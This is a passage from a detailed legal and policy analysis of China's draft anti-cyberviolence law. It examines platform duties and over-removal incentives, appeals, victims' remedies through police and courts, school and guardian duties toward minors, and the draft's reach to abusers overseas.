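Article 25 would have the CAC, the police and the culture and broadcasting authorities inspect how platforms carry out their duties. Platforms would have to promptly provide "necessary" support and assistance when officials inspect them or collect evidence. The article does not require a court order or a written request, or limit the data officials may ask for, although other laws might.

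Zhou reads this together with Article 54, which would make a platform jointly liable if it knew or should have known about a user's cyberviolence and failed to act. He thinks the two articles would give companies a substantial incentive to give the Chinese authorities access to user data and internal records. For companies based in the United States, such disclosures might conflict with American export controls, sanctions or blocking statutes. Zhou thinks they may also be in tension with China's own controls on exporting data.

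Police requests for message contents can create a more ordinary conflict between laws. If an American games company stores its Chinese players' chats in California and the Chinese police ask for the messages of a player suspected of harassment, the company might have to break either American or Chinese law. American law generally bars such a company from giving message contents directly to a foreign government unless the two governments have an agreement covering such requests, and the United States has no such agreement with China. Storing the chats in China would reduce the conflict but make them easier for the police to obtain.

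### Why platforms may delete too much

A platform that leaves cyberviolence online risks fines and joint liability, while deleting a lawful post usually loses it only a little traffic and annoys one user. Suppose each abusive post left online costs the platform 100 yuan on average, and each lawful post wrongly deleted costs it 2 yuan. It would then save money by deleting any post with more than about a 2% chance of being abusive. These amounts are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. The duty to act immediately adds to it by leaving less time to read the context.

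Platforms are often unsure what counts as cyberviolence. At a seminar in late 2024, Douyin's legal staff said they found it hard to distinguish from reasonable criticism and had no clear standard for how large an attack must be to qualify, according to the business news outlet Yicai. In September 2026 Douyin promised to define and publish its criteria more clearly.

Yin Bo, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that such difficulties were real, but he does not think the draft imposes an unrealistic, absolute liability. In his view, it calls for a regular system of risk control, and platforms can no longer avoid responsibility by claiming to be neutral, because their recommendations can amplify abuse. Article 16 partly supports his view, since it applies only to information that a platform has found. But the phrase "should have known" in Article 54 weakens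 his argument, because a victim can often argue after an attack that the platform ought to have noticed it.

Commercial interests also limit over-removal. Arguments attract viewers, and a platform that deletes too many popular posts may lose users to a rival. This protects a famous blogger more than someone with 40 followers, whose comment the platform can delete with almost no commercial loss.

### Reasons, appeals and restoration

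Article 22 is the draft's main protection against such mistakes. A platform that restricts or suspends an account over cyberviolence must tell the user why and how to challenge the decision. The user can appeal to the platform, which must promptly accept the appeal and check the facts. If the appeal succeeds, the platform must lift the measures immediately.

The only time limit before that last step is "promptly." If a platform suspends a local reporter on the day of a chemical leak and restores the account three weeks later, the appeal has succeeded too late for the reporter to cover the leak there as it happened. The draft does not require a different reviewer, or even a human, to decide the appeal, and it provides no compensation for lost earnings. Whoever decides the appeal works for the same company and faces the same imbalance, because restoring a post that later proves abusive could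 bring a penalty.

No outside body reviews the result. Chinese law lets people challenge a government agency's decision through administrative review or a lawsuit, but these routes normally don't cover a platform's decision, because it is the act of a private company. The user could still sue for breach of the user agreement, but the case would take far longer than most online controversies last.

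The DSA goes further on each of these points. Users have at least six months to complain, and a platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions are not binding. The DSA's rules cover action against individual posts as well as accounts, even if the platform has only made a post harder to find. Article 22 of the Chinese draft refers to measures against accounts, so a user whose comment disappears but whose account still works may have no right to reasons or an appeal.

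### What the removal figures measure

Chinese platforms regularly publish the results of the CAC's "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns against harmful online content. One weekly bulletin in the campaign against cyberviolence, Tencent's *关于持续开展“清朗·网络暴力专项治理行动”的公告（第172期）* (2026), reported that the company had blocked more than 198,000 pieces of "unfriendly" content and acted on more than 18,000 violations. The items included 863 that involved doxxing, including offers to do it for others. Tencent also acted on 94 accounts and permanently banned seven.

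"Unfriendly" is much broader than Article 2's definition, since it can include a single rude reply. The total therefore measures how much Tencent's filters stopped, not how much cyberviolence there was.

Douyin's larger totals mostly concern problems other than abuse. In the month to late August 2026, it acted on 1.4534 million videos and 597,500 accounts linked to malicious marketing, according to Yicai's *抖音：近一个月累计处置恶意营销号相关违规短视频145.34万条、违规账号59.75万个* (2026). This could mean a posting ban or only fewer recommendations. Another Qinglang campaign, against fake personas, led Douyin to remove more than 47,000 videos between 1 and 22 October. One showed a staged rescue of a homeless man, according to Beijing News's *抖音：利用“小海”AI形象卖惨带货相关账号及内容已被处置* (2026).

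None of these announcements includes the number of appeals or restored posts. Tencent's bulletin suggests that Article 22 might cover few removals. That week, the company blocked 198,000 pieces of content and acted on 94 accounts. The article would clearly have given the account holders a right of appeal, but probably not most of the people who wrote the blocked content.

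## What victims can ask of platforms, police and courts

Victims of online abuse in China can already complain to the platform, report the abuse to the police or go to court. The 2023 judicial opinions acknowledged that this is hard in practice because the attackers are often strangers, victims struggle to identify them and gather evidence, and the cost is extremely high.

Jiang Yuan met all of these difficulties in July 2026, as Li Cong reported for the *Beijing News*. After a quarrel between fan groups, people took her holiday photographs from a social platform, combined them with pictures of other women and added insulting captions about a crackdown on vice. The faces were blurred, but the women recognised themselves. Jiang filed dozens of complaints with several platforms. The platforms rejected some, and in other cases hid the post without seriously restricting the account behind it.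 When a comment was removed, its author returned with another account. By late August she had evidence on 60 or 70 accounts.

### Tools and complaints on the platform

Article 14 would require platforms to let users block strangers or particular accounts and stop others from reposting or commenting on their posts. A platform that finds a user at risk of cyberviolence would have to warn them prominently and explain these tools. If the user is a child, elderly or disabled, or if the abuse could have serious consequences such as physical or financial harm, the platform would also have to offer guidance and assistance, help the user switch on the protections, and report to the CAC, the police and other departments.

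Blocking works best when the abuse goes directly to the victim, since one setting can stop messages from many strangers. It would have done little for Jiang, because her attackers posted the pictures in other people's comment sections. It also has a drawback for anyone who works online. A shop owner who turns off comments, for example, loses customers' questions along with the insults.

The evidence tool in Article 17 could save victims more money and effort. Jiang had spent almost 1,000 yuan on screen-recording software that charged 30 yuan for about three minutes of evidence. Wang Shuwen, a lawyer at the Beijing Qianqian Law Firm, told Li Cong that victims need to keep the page's content and link and the poster's name and user ID, and often don't know what will count as evidence. People whose intimate pictures have leaked may not dare to ask anyone for help, so they search for the pictures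 and take screenshots alone. A button that recorded everything at once would spare victims some of this.

Article 17 does not specify what the button must record or whether courts must accept that record. Wang also wants platforms to save the time of posting, the account's unique identifier and the location of its IP address, which help identify the poster and determine which court can hear the case. Victims would struggle to reconstruct these details later, though saving them would add little work for a platform.

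Under Article 18, a user who suffers cyberviolence can notify the platform and ask it to delete or block the material or disable links to it. The platform must promptly take "necessary measures". The Civil Code already gives people a similar right, so the article changes little. Article 18 may even be narrower because it refers to "users", so a woman whose face appears in a fake video on an app she has never joined might have to rely on the Civil Code.

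A victim could also complain under Article 36, which lets anyone report a risk of cyberviolence to a platform or a government department. Both must promptly accept and handle complaints, and platforms must tell complainants the outcome, with priority for groups such as minors and disabled people. But Article 36 sets no deadline and does not require reasons for a refusal. Only people whose accounts a platform has restricted can appeal under Article 22, so a victim whose complaint fails would have to try a regulator or a court.

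Attackers can also use complaints against their targets. Wang Zhihao, a pet blogger who campaigns against animal cruelty, told Li Cong that people sometimes mass-reported his posts. He said platforms often responded by limiting his reach, removing posts or closing accounts, while his own reports of suspected cruelty got no effective response. Faster handling of complaints could make this worse, and Article 36 contains no measure against people who complain in bad faith.

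### What the police would have to do

Article 26 requires police to respond promptly, stop the unlawful conduct and collect evidence when victims report that cyberviolence has endangered their personal safety. This would clearly apply if strangers had published a woman's address and begun to gather outside her door. It is less clear whether the article covers someone whom the abuse has driven close to suicide, although that is the danger in the cases that led to the draft. The words "personal safety" are broad enough to include the risk of suicide, and the final law should include it expressly.

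In less urgent cases, Article 39 requires the police to investigate promptly "in accordance with relevant provisions" and give victims necessary support. Caixin described the draft as opening new legal avenues for victims to seek police intervention, but the quoted phrase keeps the existing thresholds for opening a case. Jiang went to a police station on 13 July and received a notice a week later that the police had opened a case. Officers then passed it to the cyber police, who thought the impact was small and did not obtain the account holders' details, a decision Article 39 might not have changed.

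Chinese police can punish conduct that falls short of a crime with fines or short detention under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. If that law calls for no such punishment, Article 40 of the draft would let police issue a written warning that identifies the abuser, describes the facts, prohibits further cyberviolence and explains the legal consequences.

Article 40's warning is almost certainly modeled on the one in China's domestic violence law, which has very similar wording. Under that law, the victim also receives a copy of the warning and a court can use it as evidence, but Article 40 provides for neither. A copy would be valuable to someone like Jiang because it would contain the abuser's identity and an official account of the facts. But giving the victim a copy could be unfair to the person warned, because the warning labels them an abuser without a hearing and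 Article 40 has no procedure for challenging it.

### The personality-rights injunction

A court case can take months, but victims can ask for an order to stop the abuse before judgment. Article 997 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, allows these orders to protect personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. Victims need evidence that a violation is happening or about to happen, and that delay would cause harm that is difficult to repair. Chambers' *Defamation & Reputation Management 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that a victim can obtain an order even before the harmful content appears.

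The injunction has been less useful in practice. Xinmin Weekly reported in 2023 that getting one took so long that victims might do better to ask the platform to delete the material, and go to court only if the platform disputed that the posts were unlawful. The law professor Zhu Wei blamed the courts, telling the magazine that victims asked to use Article 997 but judges would not let them.

Article 37 of the draft would address Zhu's complaint by requiring courts to accept any application that meets the conditions. Victims could apply to the local court where they live, where the abuser lives or does business, or where the violation took place. Being able to apply close to home would help victims whose abusers live far away. If the victim is a child, lacks full legal capacity or cannot apply because of threats, a guardian, close relative, school, women's federation, disabled persons' federation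 or neighbourhood or village committee could apply instead. The court would enforce the order, with help from the police.

But Article 37 adds a condition that Article 997 does not have: the platform must have failed to take the necessary measures required by law. This fits the advice in Xinmin Weekly and would keep simple cases out of court. The condition works badly when the platform complies but the abuser keeps coming back. Suppose a platform deletes a man's posts about his former girlfriend within an hour, and he opens a new account every evening. She needs an order against him, but he could argue that the platform has done everything required of it.

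The condition also conflicts with the promise to stop abuse that is "about to" happen. If a man threatens to publish a woman's intimate pictures tomorrow, there may be nothing yet for the platform to remove. She could still apply under the Civil Code, unless judges decided that the more specific rule applied instead. Deleting the condition, or limiting it to orders against platforms, would solve both problems.

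Article 37 sets no deadline for a decision. Chinese courts must rule on protection orders in domestic violence cases within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Online abuse can do most of its damage within days, so a similar limit would probably help victims more than the duty to accept their applications.

### Private prosecution and the Hangzhou case

Insult and defamation are crimes in China, but the victim normally has to bring a private prosecution, which means taking the case to court, identifying the accused and supplying the evidence. Public prosecutors take over only if the offence seriously harms public order and the national interest. The rule lets people keep private quarrels private, but it works much better for disputes between neighbours than for abuse from anonymous accounts.

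The best-known test of this rule began in Hangzhou in July 2020. A shopkeeper secretly filmed a woman surnamed Gu as she collected a parcel. He and a friend faked chat messages to make it look as if she was having an affair with a courier, and the story spread from a WeChat group across the internet. Gu lost her job and developed depression. The police detained both men for nine days in August, but she wanted a criminal conviction and began a private prosecution in October.

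The court accepted her case in December. Later that month local prosecutors advised the police to open their own investigation, and the case became a public prosecution. The prosecutors reasoned that the men had picked an ordinary member of the public at random, and that the rumour had spread so widely online that it harmed public order as well as Gu. In April 2021 the court sentenced each man to a year in prison, suspended for two years.

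The 2023 judicial opinions turned this reasoning into general guidance. Public prosecution is appropriate, for example, when the abuse leads to suicide, or when attackers target ordinary people at random and the material spreads widely and draws many vulgar or malicious comments. The opinions direct courts to transfer a private case to the police if it meets this standard.

Public prosecutors take few abusers to criminal court. They charged 415 people with insult or defamation between 2019 and September 2023, fewer than 90 a year nationwide. That figure excludes private prosecutions, and neither CCTV's summary of the draft nor Legal Daily's gives the number of private prosecutions, the share that ended in conviction or the number of injunctions. The CAC should publish these numbers with the next version, because without them nobody will be able to tell whether the law has made a difference.

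Article 41 of the draft requires courts to accept private prosecutions promptly if they meet the legal conditions. If a victim has genuine difficulty providing evidence, the court must ask the police for help, and the police must cooperate. Under the current Criminal Law, a court only "may" ask. Wang Shuwen told Li Cong that the change struck her because it would turn police help from a vague possibility into a clear duty.

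The draft would help victims, but less than it first appears. Under the 2023 opinions, police must already identify the abuser and collect evidence of how far the material spread if a court asks them to. The draft would require courts to ask, but judges would still decide whether the victim's difficulty in providing evidence is genuine. A victim who cannot name the accused may not meet the conditions for bringing a case, so police need to help before the court accepts it, as they do under the 2023 opinions.

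Wang also saw a gap in how cases move from private to public prosecution. The draft has prosecutors notify the police when they believe a case calls for public prosecution. That is roughly what happened to Gu, whose case had become national news. Wang's firm wants the law to let courts transfer cases too, as the 2023 opinions do, so that a victim whose case no prosecutor has noticed is not limited to private prosecution.

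### Civil claims, damages and the cost of winning

Civil claims have a lower standard of proof than criminal cases, and a victim can ask for an apology or money. According to Chambers, a court can order the defendant to publish the apology on the website where the harmful content appeared. Xinhua reported that the draft would also let individuals claim damages when cyberviolence causes serious mental harm. The Civil Code already contains this right in nearly the same words, so the clause mainly confirms that the right covers online abuse.

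A victim who wins in court can still spend more than she recovers. Xiao Ye, a woman from Hubei, told Li Cong that an opponent in an online game had used her identity card photograph as a profile picture in May 2024 and sent her threats. Another player later spread her identity card details in a public channel. She reported the abuse to the police several times without result, then sued two people the platform had identified. Both said they had got the information from group chats. Both had to apologise, and one had to pay 2,750 yuan, including notary and court fees, while the other had to pay 500 yuan.

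Xiao Ye spent almost 10,000 yuan over nearly two years, about three times what she won. She developed anxiety and depression, and she never found out who had exposed her details first. One defendant responded by posting the judgment in the game's chat group without hiding Xiao Ye's personal information.

She asked the CAC to make abusers pay their victims' legal fees. Courts can already include lawyers' fees in damages for online violations of personality rights, but they don't have to. Making these awards the normal rule would matter more than repeating the right to damages for mental harm. Song Jiu, who collected internet users' suggestions and sent six to the CAC, wondered whether the law should also set clear standards for compensation by individual abusers. A minimum award would make small claims more worthwhile, but it could be harsh on someone who had posted a single comment in a large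 pile-on.

Identifying the defendant remains the largest obstacle in civil cases. A lawyer told Jiang that she would first have to sue the platform to learn who was behind an anonymous account, which would cost 5,000 yuan in legal fees for one account. At that rate, identifying 60 people would cost 300,000 yuan, although she could presumably combine some of the claims. Article 12 ensures that the platform has users' real identities, but nothing in the draft's first 40 articles gives a victim a quicker way to obtain them. The police help in Article 41 is for private prosecutions.

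A judge could instead order the platform to disclose the abuser's identity as a first step in the claim against them, after checking that the claim has some merit. This would spare victims a separate lawsuit and still protect anonymous critics from companies or officials who only want to learn their names.

Under the draft, prosecutors may support lawsuits by minors, disabled people and other "specific groups", according to CCTV, but an ordinary adult like Jiang might not qualify. Cao reported that judicial authorities would have to tell victims and their families about their right to apply for legal aid. People who qualify for neither prosecutors' support nor legal aid may find it more practical to sue the platform, because Article 54 would make it jointly liable in some cases and it is much easier to find than 60 anonymous users.

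## Schools and the protection of minors

Lawsuits take too long to help a child while classmates are mocking her. Articles 28 and 29 of the draft give duties to adults at school and at home, and Articles 14 and 36 set rules for how platforms treat children and other vulnerable users.

### What schools would have to do

Article 28 would require education authorities to guide schools to teach pupils about cyberviolence as part of the curriculum. The lessons should improve pupils' understanding of the internet and the law, and prepare them to guard against abuse and refuse to take part in it.

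Under the article's second paragraph, a school that finds a pupil under 18 suffering or committing cyberviolence must promptly stop the conduct, take preventive measures, provide psychological crisis intervention and inform the pupil's guardian. The duty to provide psychological help covers abusers as well as victims, which makes sense because a child who has led an attack may become the next target once classmates find out.

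If ten pupils spend a week insulting a 14-year-old boy in a class chat group and share a face-swapped video of him, the school cannot delete the video, but it can complain to the platform. Teachers know the pupils and can speak to them the next morning, so the school can also work out who the attackers are, which police and courts find difficult. Schools have much less power when the abuse comes from strangers. In those cases, they can probably do the most good by looking after the victim and helping his family save evidence.

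Article 28 applies wherever the abuse takes place, so a school could not ignore abuse in a chat group just because pupils used it at home. The existing Provisions on School Protection of Minors, in force since September 2021, concern pupils' rights while they study and live at school. The wider duty fits how children use phones, but it also makes teachers responsible for evenings and holidays, when they see little of what pupils do.

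Schools' duty to step in covers only cyberviolence, so one cruel message would usually not trigger it. A sensible teacher would deal with the message anyway, and the final law could explicitly require schools to act on early signs.

University students would get less protection because the second paragraph of Article 28 covers only minors. It would not have applied to Zheng Linghua, who was 23 when she died. Universities could still offer counselling, but Article 28 would not oblige them to step in.

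### What happens if a school does nothing

Article 28 contains no penalty, but the penalties chapter could cover schools. The CAC's summary of the draft lists platforms and influential account holders among those who would face liability, and ends the list with the Chinese equivalent of "etc." CMS's account of the penalties does not mention schools.

Other laws partly fill this gap. Under the Law on the Protection of Minors, authorities can already order a school to correct failures in how it handles bullying, and can discipline the responsible staff if the school refuses or the case is serious. The Civil Code can also make a school liable when a pupil suffers physical harm there because the school neglected its duties. A family could cite Article 28 as evidence of those duties, though the school might argue that the harm happened elsewhere.

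Heavy penalties could discourage schools from looking for cyberviolence, because the duty to act begins when a school "finds" it and a head teacher who fears punishment may prefer not to look. Penalising schools that conceal abuse or ignore a complaint would be safer than judging them by the number of cases they report, since a high number may mean that pupils trust the staff.

### Guardians' duties

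Article 29 requires guardians to improve their understanding of the internet, control their own behaviour online, and educate, guide and supervise their children. They must also set an example. A father who insults strangers in a neighbourhood chat group would be failing in this duty even if he taught his son good manners.

The article sets no penalty of its own, but it could matter in a civil case. Under the Civil Code, guardians are generally liable for harm their children cause, but a court can reduce that liability if the guardians properly carried out their duties. A mother whose daughter spread a classmate's private photographs might therefore point to the rules she had set and the conversations they had had. It would be unfair to expect the same supervision from every family. Many rural children live with grandparents while their parents work in distant cities, and a grandmother who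 rarely uses a smartphone will struggle to supervise a teenager's constant use of one.

Outside help could come from social work organisations. Under Article 35, the state supports those that offer victims psychological help, legal advice and guidance on family education. Article 7 gives a similar supporting role to the Communist Youth League, women's federations and disabled persons' federations. Neither article guarantees funding or gives families a right to a counsellor.

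### What platforms owe vulnerable users

Article 14 would require platforms to give minors, elderly people and disabled people extra help against cyberviolence, and to notify the authorities of risks to these users. If a platform found signs of a crime, it would have to report them to the police promptly.

The protective help could be valuable to a child who doesn't know how to block 50 accounts at once. The reporting duty is more questionable. It applies whenever there is a risk, however minor, and whether or not the child wants the police involved. Read literally, it would require a police report about two 12-year-olds who keep insulting each other in a game. Officers with thousands of such reports could easily miss a report about a child in danger. A better rule would require immediate reports only for threats, sexual images, blackmail and signs of self-harm, and leave ordinary quarrels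 to families and schools.

A platform also has to know who needs extra help before it can give it. The state identity service's network number doesn't show a person's age or whether they have a disability, and many children use a parent's account. Platforms could ask people to declare a disability, but that would create another sensitive record for attackers to steal. Platforms could avoid most of this problem by offering the same help to anyone who asks.

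Article 36 gives priority to complaints involving minors, disabled people and "other groups", which could include elderly people. Because the priority attaches to the complaint rather than the person filing it, a teacher or parent should be able to use it on a child's behalf. This matters for children who have no account on the app where the abuse appears, because Article 14 protects only users. Even with priority, a complaint may still wait several days if the queue is slow.

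### The minors' mode

Article 14 would require livestreaming, audio, video and social networking services to serve minors through a minors' mode, a restricted version of the app. These services would also have to give guardians a prominent and convenient way to receive warnings about cyberviolence and see how the child uses the service. The article leaves the design of the mode to other rules.

The CAC published a separate draft on minors' internet use on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 17 October. The draft would allow companies to provide social networking to children under 16 only through a minors' mode, according to People's Daily Online's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026). The same rule would apply to AI services that may affect minors' thinking. The mode would have to identify harmful information, protect personal data, prevent addiction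 and help guardians supervise.

The September draft sets the age limit for these services at 16, while Article 14 refers to minors, which in Chinese law means everyone under 18. A 17-year-old girl might therefore have the ordinary version of an app under the September draft but the restricted version, with alerts to her parents, under Article 14. Article 14 defers to other laws and state rules, so the lower age could prevail, but the CAC is responsible for both drafts and could easily settle the question.

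The September draft would also remove some of the situations in which abuse starts by barring companies from offering minors social networking with strangers and barring children under 16 from hosting livestreams. Those children could still watch livestreams in the minors' mode. Zheng Ning, a law scholar at the Communication University of China, defended the ban on hosting in China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026), arguing partly that younger children are susceptible to cyberbullying.

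These limits would reduce attacks by strangers more than attacks by classmates, who already know the victim and can use an ordinary chat group. A ban on contact with strangers would also make it harder for a lonely 15-year-old with a rare illness to meet others like her, which may be easier online than in her town. Liu Ying, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told China Daily that children's judgement develops gradually and that the risks differ by age. Her argument supports giving older teenagers more freedom, which Article 14 does not explicitly do.

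### How common cyberbullying is among Chinese minors

Estimates of how many minors experience cyberbullying vary widely. In a 2018 national survey of school pupils by the Communist Youth League and the China Internet Network Information Center, 15.6% of minors said they had experienced *wangluo baoli*, the term the draft law uses. The most common forms were mockery or verbal abuse, malicious harassment and the exposure of personal information. Some pupils also reported harassment of their friends and relatives.

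Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2013) found a much higher rate in *Cyberbullying and its risk factors among Chinese high school students*. Of 1,438 pupils in central China, 56.9% had been bullied online and 34.8% had bullied someone else. Part of the gap probably comes from wording, since a pupil who remembers one nasty message may not call it "violence". The 2013 study also covered only older pupils in one region.

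The two figures give a sense of scale, but neither measures cyberviolence as Article 2 defines it, and both are too old to show how often pupils now make fake images of each other with AI. People's Daily Online reported that China had more than 200 million internet users aged 6 to 19 at the end of 2025. If the 2018 rate applied to all of them, about 31 million would have experienced some form of online abuse. Even a small fraction of that number would overwhelm the police if platforms reported every case.

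About a third of pupils in Zhou and colleagues' sample admitted bullying others, and some of them were probably victims too. School lessons that treat pupils only as possible victims would not address this bullying.

### Whether school programmes work

School programmes reduce cyberbullying slightly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (Polanin, Espelage and colleagues, 2022) combined 50 studies with 45,371 participants. The programmes reduced perpetration by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much pupils differ from each other) and victimisation by 0.13. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

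If 156 of every 1,000 pupils would otherwise be victims, as in the 2018 survey, and experiences of abuse follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.13 standard deviations would leave roughly 127 victims. An earlier review by Gaffney, Farrington and colleagues (2019), *Are cyberbullying intervention and prevention programs effective?*, estimated that programmes reduced victimisation by about 14%, which would leave 134. Preventing 22 to 29 cases per 1,000 pupils would be worthwhile in a country with so many pupils, but most of the victims would remain.

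There is less evidence about how long the benefit lasts. In Austria, Gradinger, Yanagida and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned schools to the ViSC Social Competence Program, which trains teachers and then has them work with whole classes. The reduction in cyberbullying was still present six months later. Six months is a small part of a pupil's schooling, so pupils would probably need repeat lessons as they grew older and changed apps.

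Both reviews were also published before children could easily use AI image tools, so they cannot show whether the programmes prevent AI-made abuse. Lessons on empathy and helping victims should still apply to fake pictures. But pupils may also need to learn that making one "as a joke" can cause serious harm, and that victims should save evidence and tell an adult without forwarding the picture.

Article 28 does not require teacher training or a minimum number of teaching hours. A school could comply with an annual assembly and a poster, which differ greatly from the programmes that researchers tested. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a national statute is poorly suited to setting lesson plans. The education ministry could set the details and test them by introducing the lessons in some randomly chosen schools a year before others. The 2021 Provisions already require education authorities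 to supervise and evaluate schools' work to protect pupils, which would give those authorities a basis for checking the results.

### Guardian alerts and a teenager's privacy

Both schools and platforms would tell guardians about abuse. The case for this is strong when a child is young or in danger, since a parent can stay with her, take her to a doctor or go to the police. Parents may not otherwise find out, because they can't overhear abuse on a phone or see injuries from it.

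An alert can also do harm. If classmates are tormenting a 16-year-old boy because they think he is gay, a message to his father that describes the abuse also reveals the rumour. Some parents would respond by taking the phone away, which would cut the boy off from his friends as well as his attackers. If he expects that response, he may hide the abuse from his teacher or use an account the platform does not know belongs to a minor. The alert could also endanger a child whose guardian is violent.

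Article 4 of China's Law on the Protection of Minors requires anyone who handles a matter involving a minor to protect the child's privacy and personal information and to listen to the child's views. The same law generally prohibits parents from reading the online messages of a child aged eight or over, except in an emergency that threatens the child's safety. An alert that quoted private messages would probably conflict with that rule.

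Articles 14 and 28 do not specify how much a guardian should be told. Article 28 requires the school to report "the relevant circumstances", with no exception for a child who objects or is afraid of the guardian. Article 14 refers to risk alerts and to information about how the child uses the service, but that information could range from total screen time to a list of contacts.

The alerts could protect children while revealing less about them. A platform could tell a parent that the child may be facing abuse, how serious it appears and where to get help, but leave out the messages and the names of the child's friends. A school could talk to an older pupil first and agree on what to tell the family, unless there was immediate danger. If the danger came from the guardian, the school could contact another relative or child protection officials instead. Article 37 already allows for cases where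 a guardian may not be the right person to act, by letting a school or a women's federation apply to a court on a child's behalf. Articles 14 and 28 need a similar exception.

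## Abuse that comes from outside China

Teachers, parents and local police can do little about an attacker who lives in another country. Article 3 of the draft would make such attackers answerable under Chinese law.

Its first paragraph applies the law to cyberviolence that people carry out within China. The victim can be anywhere, so the law would apply to hundreds of users in Shanghai who abused a South Korean skater, even if she had never visited China. The second paragraph covers overseas organisations and individuals who direct cyberviolence at China. It requires the authorities to deal with them and hold them liable under the law's "relevant provisions", but does not list those provisions. In Chinese legislation, *jingwai* ("overseas") normally includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so the second paragraph would probably apply to a blogger in Taipei as well as one in Toronto.

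### Whom the abuse must target

Translations of the second paragraph differ because the Chinese has no noun for the victim. It literally refers to cyberviolence "aimed at within the territory of the People's Republic of China". Wang and Woo wrote for Reuters that the law would apply to people overseas who "target the country". Kenneth Zhou supplied "persons in China" in his note for Conventus Law, and CMS supplied "persons or organisations within the PRC".

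Suppose a thousand people abroad post that China is a dictatorship. They might be liable under the Reuters wording, because they targeted the country, but not under Zhou's, because they did not attack any person in China. Article 2 supports Zhou's wording, since it requires cyberviolence to be directed at an individual or organisation and to infringe its rights. But a Chinese ministry or city government is an organisation, so posts that name one might still qualify as cyberviolence.

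Zhu Wei, the law professor Du interviewed, described the clause more broadly, as a warning to people overseas not to harm individuals or "disrupt China's online order". Article 3 does not mention online order. Adding "individuals and organisations" to its second paragraph would rule out the broadest readings.

It is also unclear where the victim has to be. A swimmer who lives in Hangzhou but is training in Australia for a month presumably still counts as a target within China. A Chinese student who has settled in London probably does not, so Article 3 would not apply if another Chinese student there abused her online. The 2022 law on telecom and online fraud has a very similar article but also covers fraud that Chinese citizens commit abroad, wherever the victim is.

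### The legal basis for reaching abroad

The second paragraph relies on effects jurisdiction, the principle that a state may regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The classic case is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which arose after a French steamer hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight people. The international court in The Hague held that Turkey could prosecute a French officer from the steamer because the effects occurred on the Turkish ship. Under a similar rule in China's Criminal Law, a crime takes place in China if either the act or its result occurs there.

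The theory works fairly well for a man in Canada who repeatedly threatens a woman in Chengdu. It is harder to apply to a public post, which people in almost every country can read. If being readable in China were enough, Chinese law would cover most of the internet. The words "aimed at" in Article 3 should prevent this, but the draft does not explain how to prove aim. Writing in Chinese, naming a victim in China or posting on a Chinese platform would be reasonable evidence.

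The *Lotus* judgment also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. China can therefore declare a foreigner liable, but its police cannot arrest him in Toronto or seize a company's servers in California.

### Whether foreign platforms have the draft's duties

An overseas abuser's liability is a separate question from a foreign platform's duties. Suppose a games company in California has Chinese players but no office in China, and one player in Chengdu harasses another through the game's chat. Article 3's first paragraph clearly covers the abuser. The draft does not specify whether the company must check identities, build an early-warning model and report the abuse to the CAC.

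Zhou thinks Article 3 "materially weakens" any assumption that a company can limit its exposure just by operating from abroad. One argument for this view is that the article's first paragraph applies the law to "preventing and governing" cyberviolence within China, and the platform duties are the draft's main means of doing so.

The argument against it is stronger. The second paragraph covers those who carry out cyberviolence, and a company does not carry out an attack just by running the chat system. Some duties are also written for platforms in China. For example, a platform that acts against an influencer agency under Article 34 must report to the internet regulator of the province where the platform is located, and the games company is not in any Chinese province. The draft also lacks the explicit wording on foreign service providers found in other Chinese laws and bills.

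This uncertainty affects victims too, because Article 37 allows an injunction only when the platform has failed to meet its legal duties. If the games company has no such duties, the abuser could argue that the company has not failed to meet any.

### How far other Chinese laws reach

Zhou compares Article 3 with the "long-arm" clauses in the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law. The comparison is sound for overseas abusers but weaker for platforms. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to companies abroad that handle the data of people in China to sell them products or services, or to analyse their behaviour. It also requires these companies to set up an office or appoint a representative in China. Article 3 has no similar test for which foreign companies it covers, and no requirement for a local office or representative.

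The Cybersecurity Law mainly governs networks within China (Article 2 of the 2016 text). It originally let the authorities freeze foreign attackers' assets only if the attackers had seriously damaged critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 extended this power to other serious threats to network security. But the law defines network security as keeping systems working and data safe, so a campaign of insults would not normally count as a threat to it.

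The police ministry's cybercrime bill, published on 31 January 2026, has the widest reach outside China. Article 2 covers Chinese citizens abroad, as well as foreign companies and individuals that serve users in China, if they break the law and harm China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

| Law or bill | Whom it reaches abroad | Special measures against them |
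|---|---|---|
| Anti-cyberviolence draft | People and organisations that direct cyberviolence at China | None in Articles 1 to 40 or the published summaries |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Mainly companies that handle the data of people in China to serve them or analyse their behaviour | A ban on supplying them with personal data |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | People and organisations that endanger China's network security | Asset freezes and other sanctions in serious cases |
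| Cybercrime bill | Chinese citizens, foreign service providers and people who spread certain false information | Blocking, asset freezes, and limits on investment and entry |

The bill ties each sanction to particular conduct. Under Article 53, the CAC could block a foreign service that has users in China and supports cybercrime. If people abroad target China with fraud, gambling, pornography or similar crimes, Article 54 would let the authorities freeze their criminal proceeds, including companies and property bought with the money. Article 56 would let the authorities refuse entry to foreigners who commit the offences listed in the bill's third chapter. Those offences include publishing false information and illegally disclosing personal data, but not insults, so Article 56 could cover some overseas doxxing and rumours.

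Article 55 is the most open to political use. If someone abroad makes or spreads false information online that harms China's sovereignty, security, development interests or public interest, the authorities could freeze their property, limit their investments and restrict their entry. Article 55 does not require a crime, although CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* describes the overseas measures as aimed at those who commit or assist cybercrime.

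### The missing sanctions

The anti-cyberviolence draft probably has no special sanctions for people overseas. Articles 1 to 40 would not let officials block a foreign service, freeze an attacker's assets or refuse an attacker entry. No such power appears in CCTV's summary of the remaining articles or in the list of penalties from CMS, a law firm that advises foreign businesses. A summary can leave out a clause, but CMS would have good reason to mention an asset freeze.

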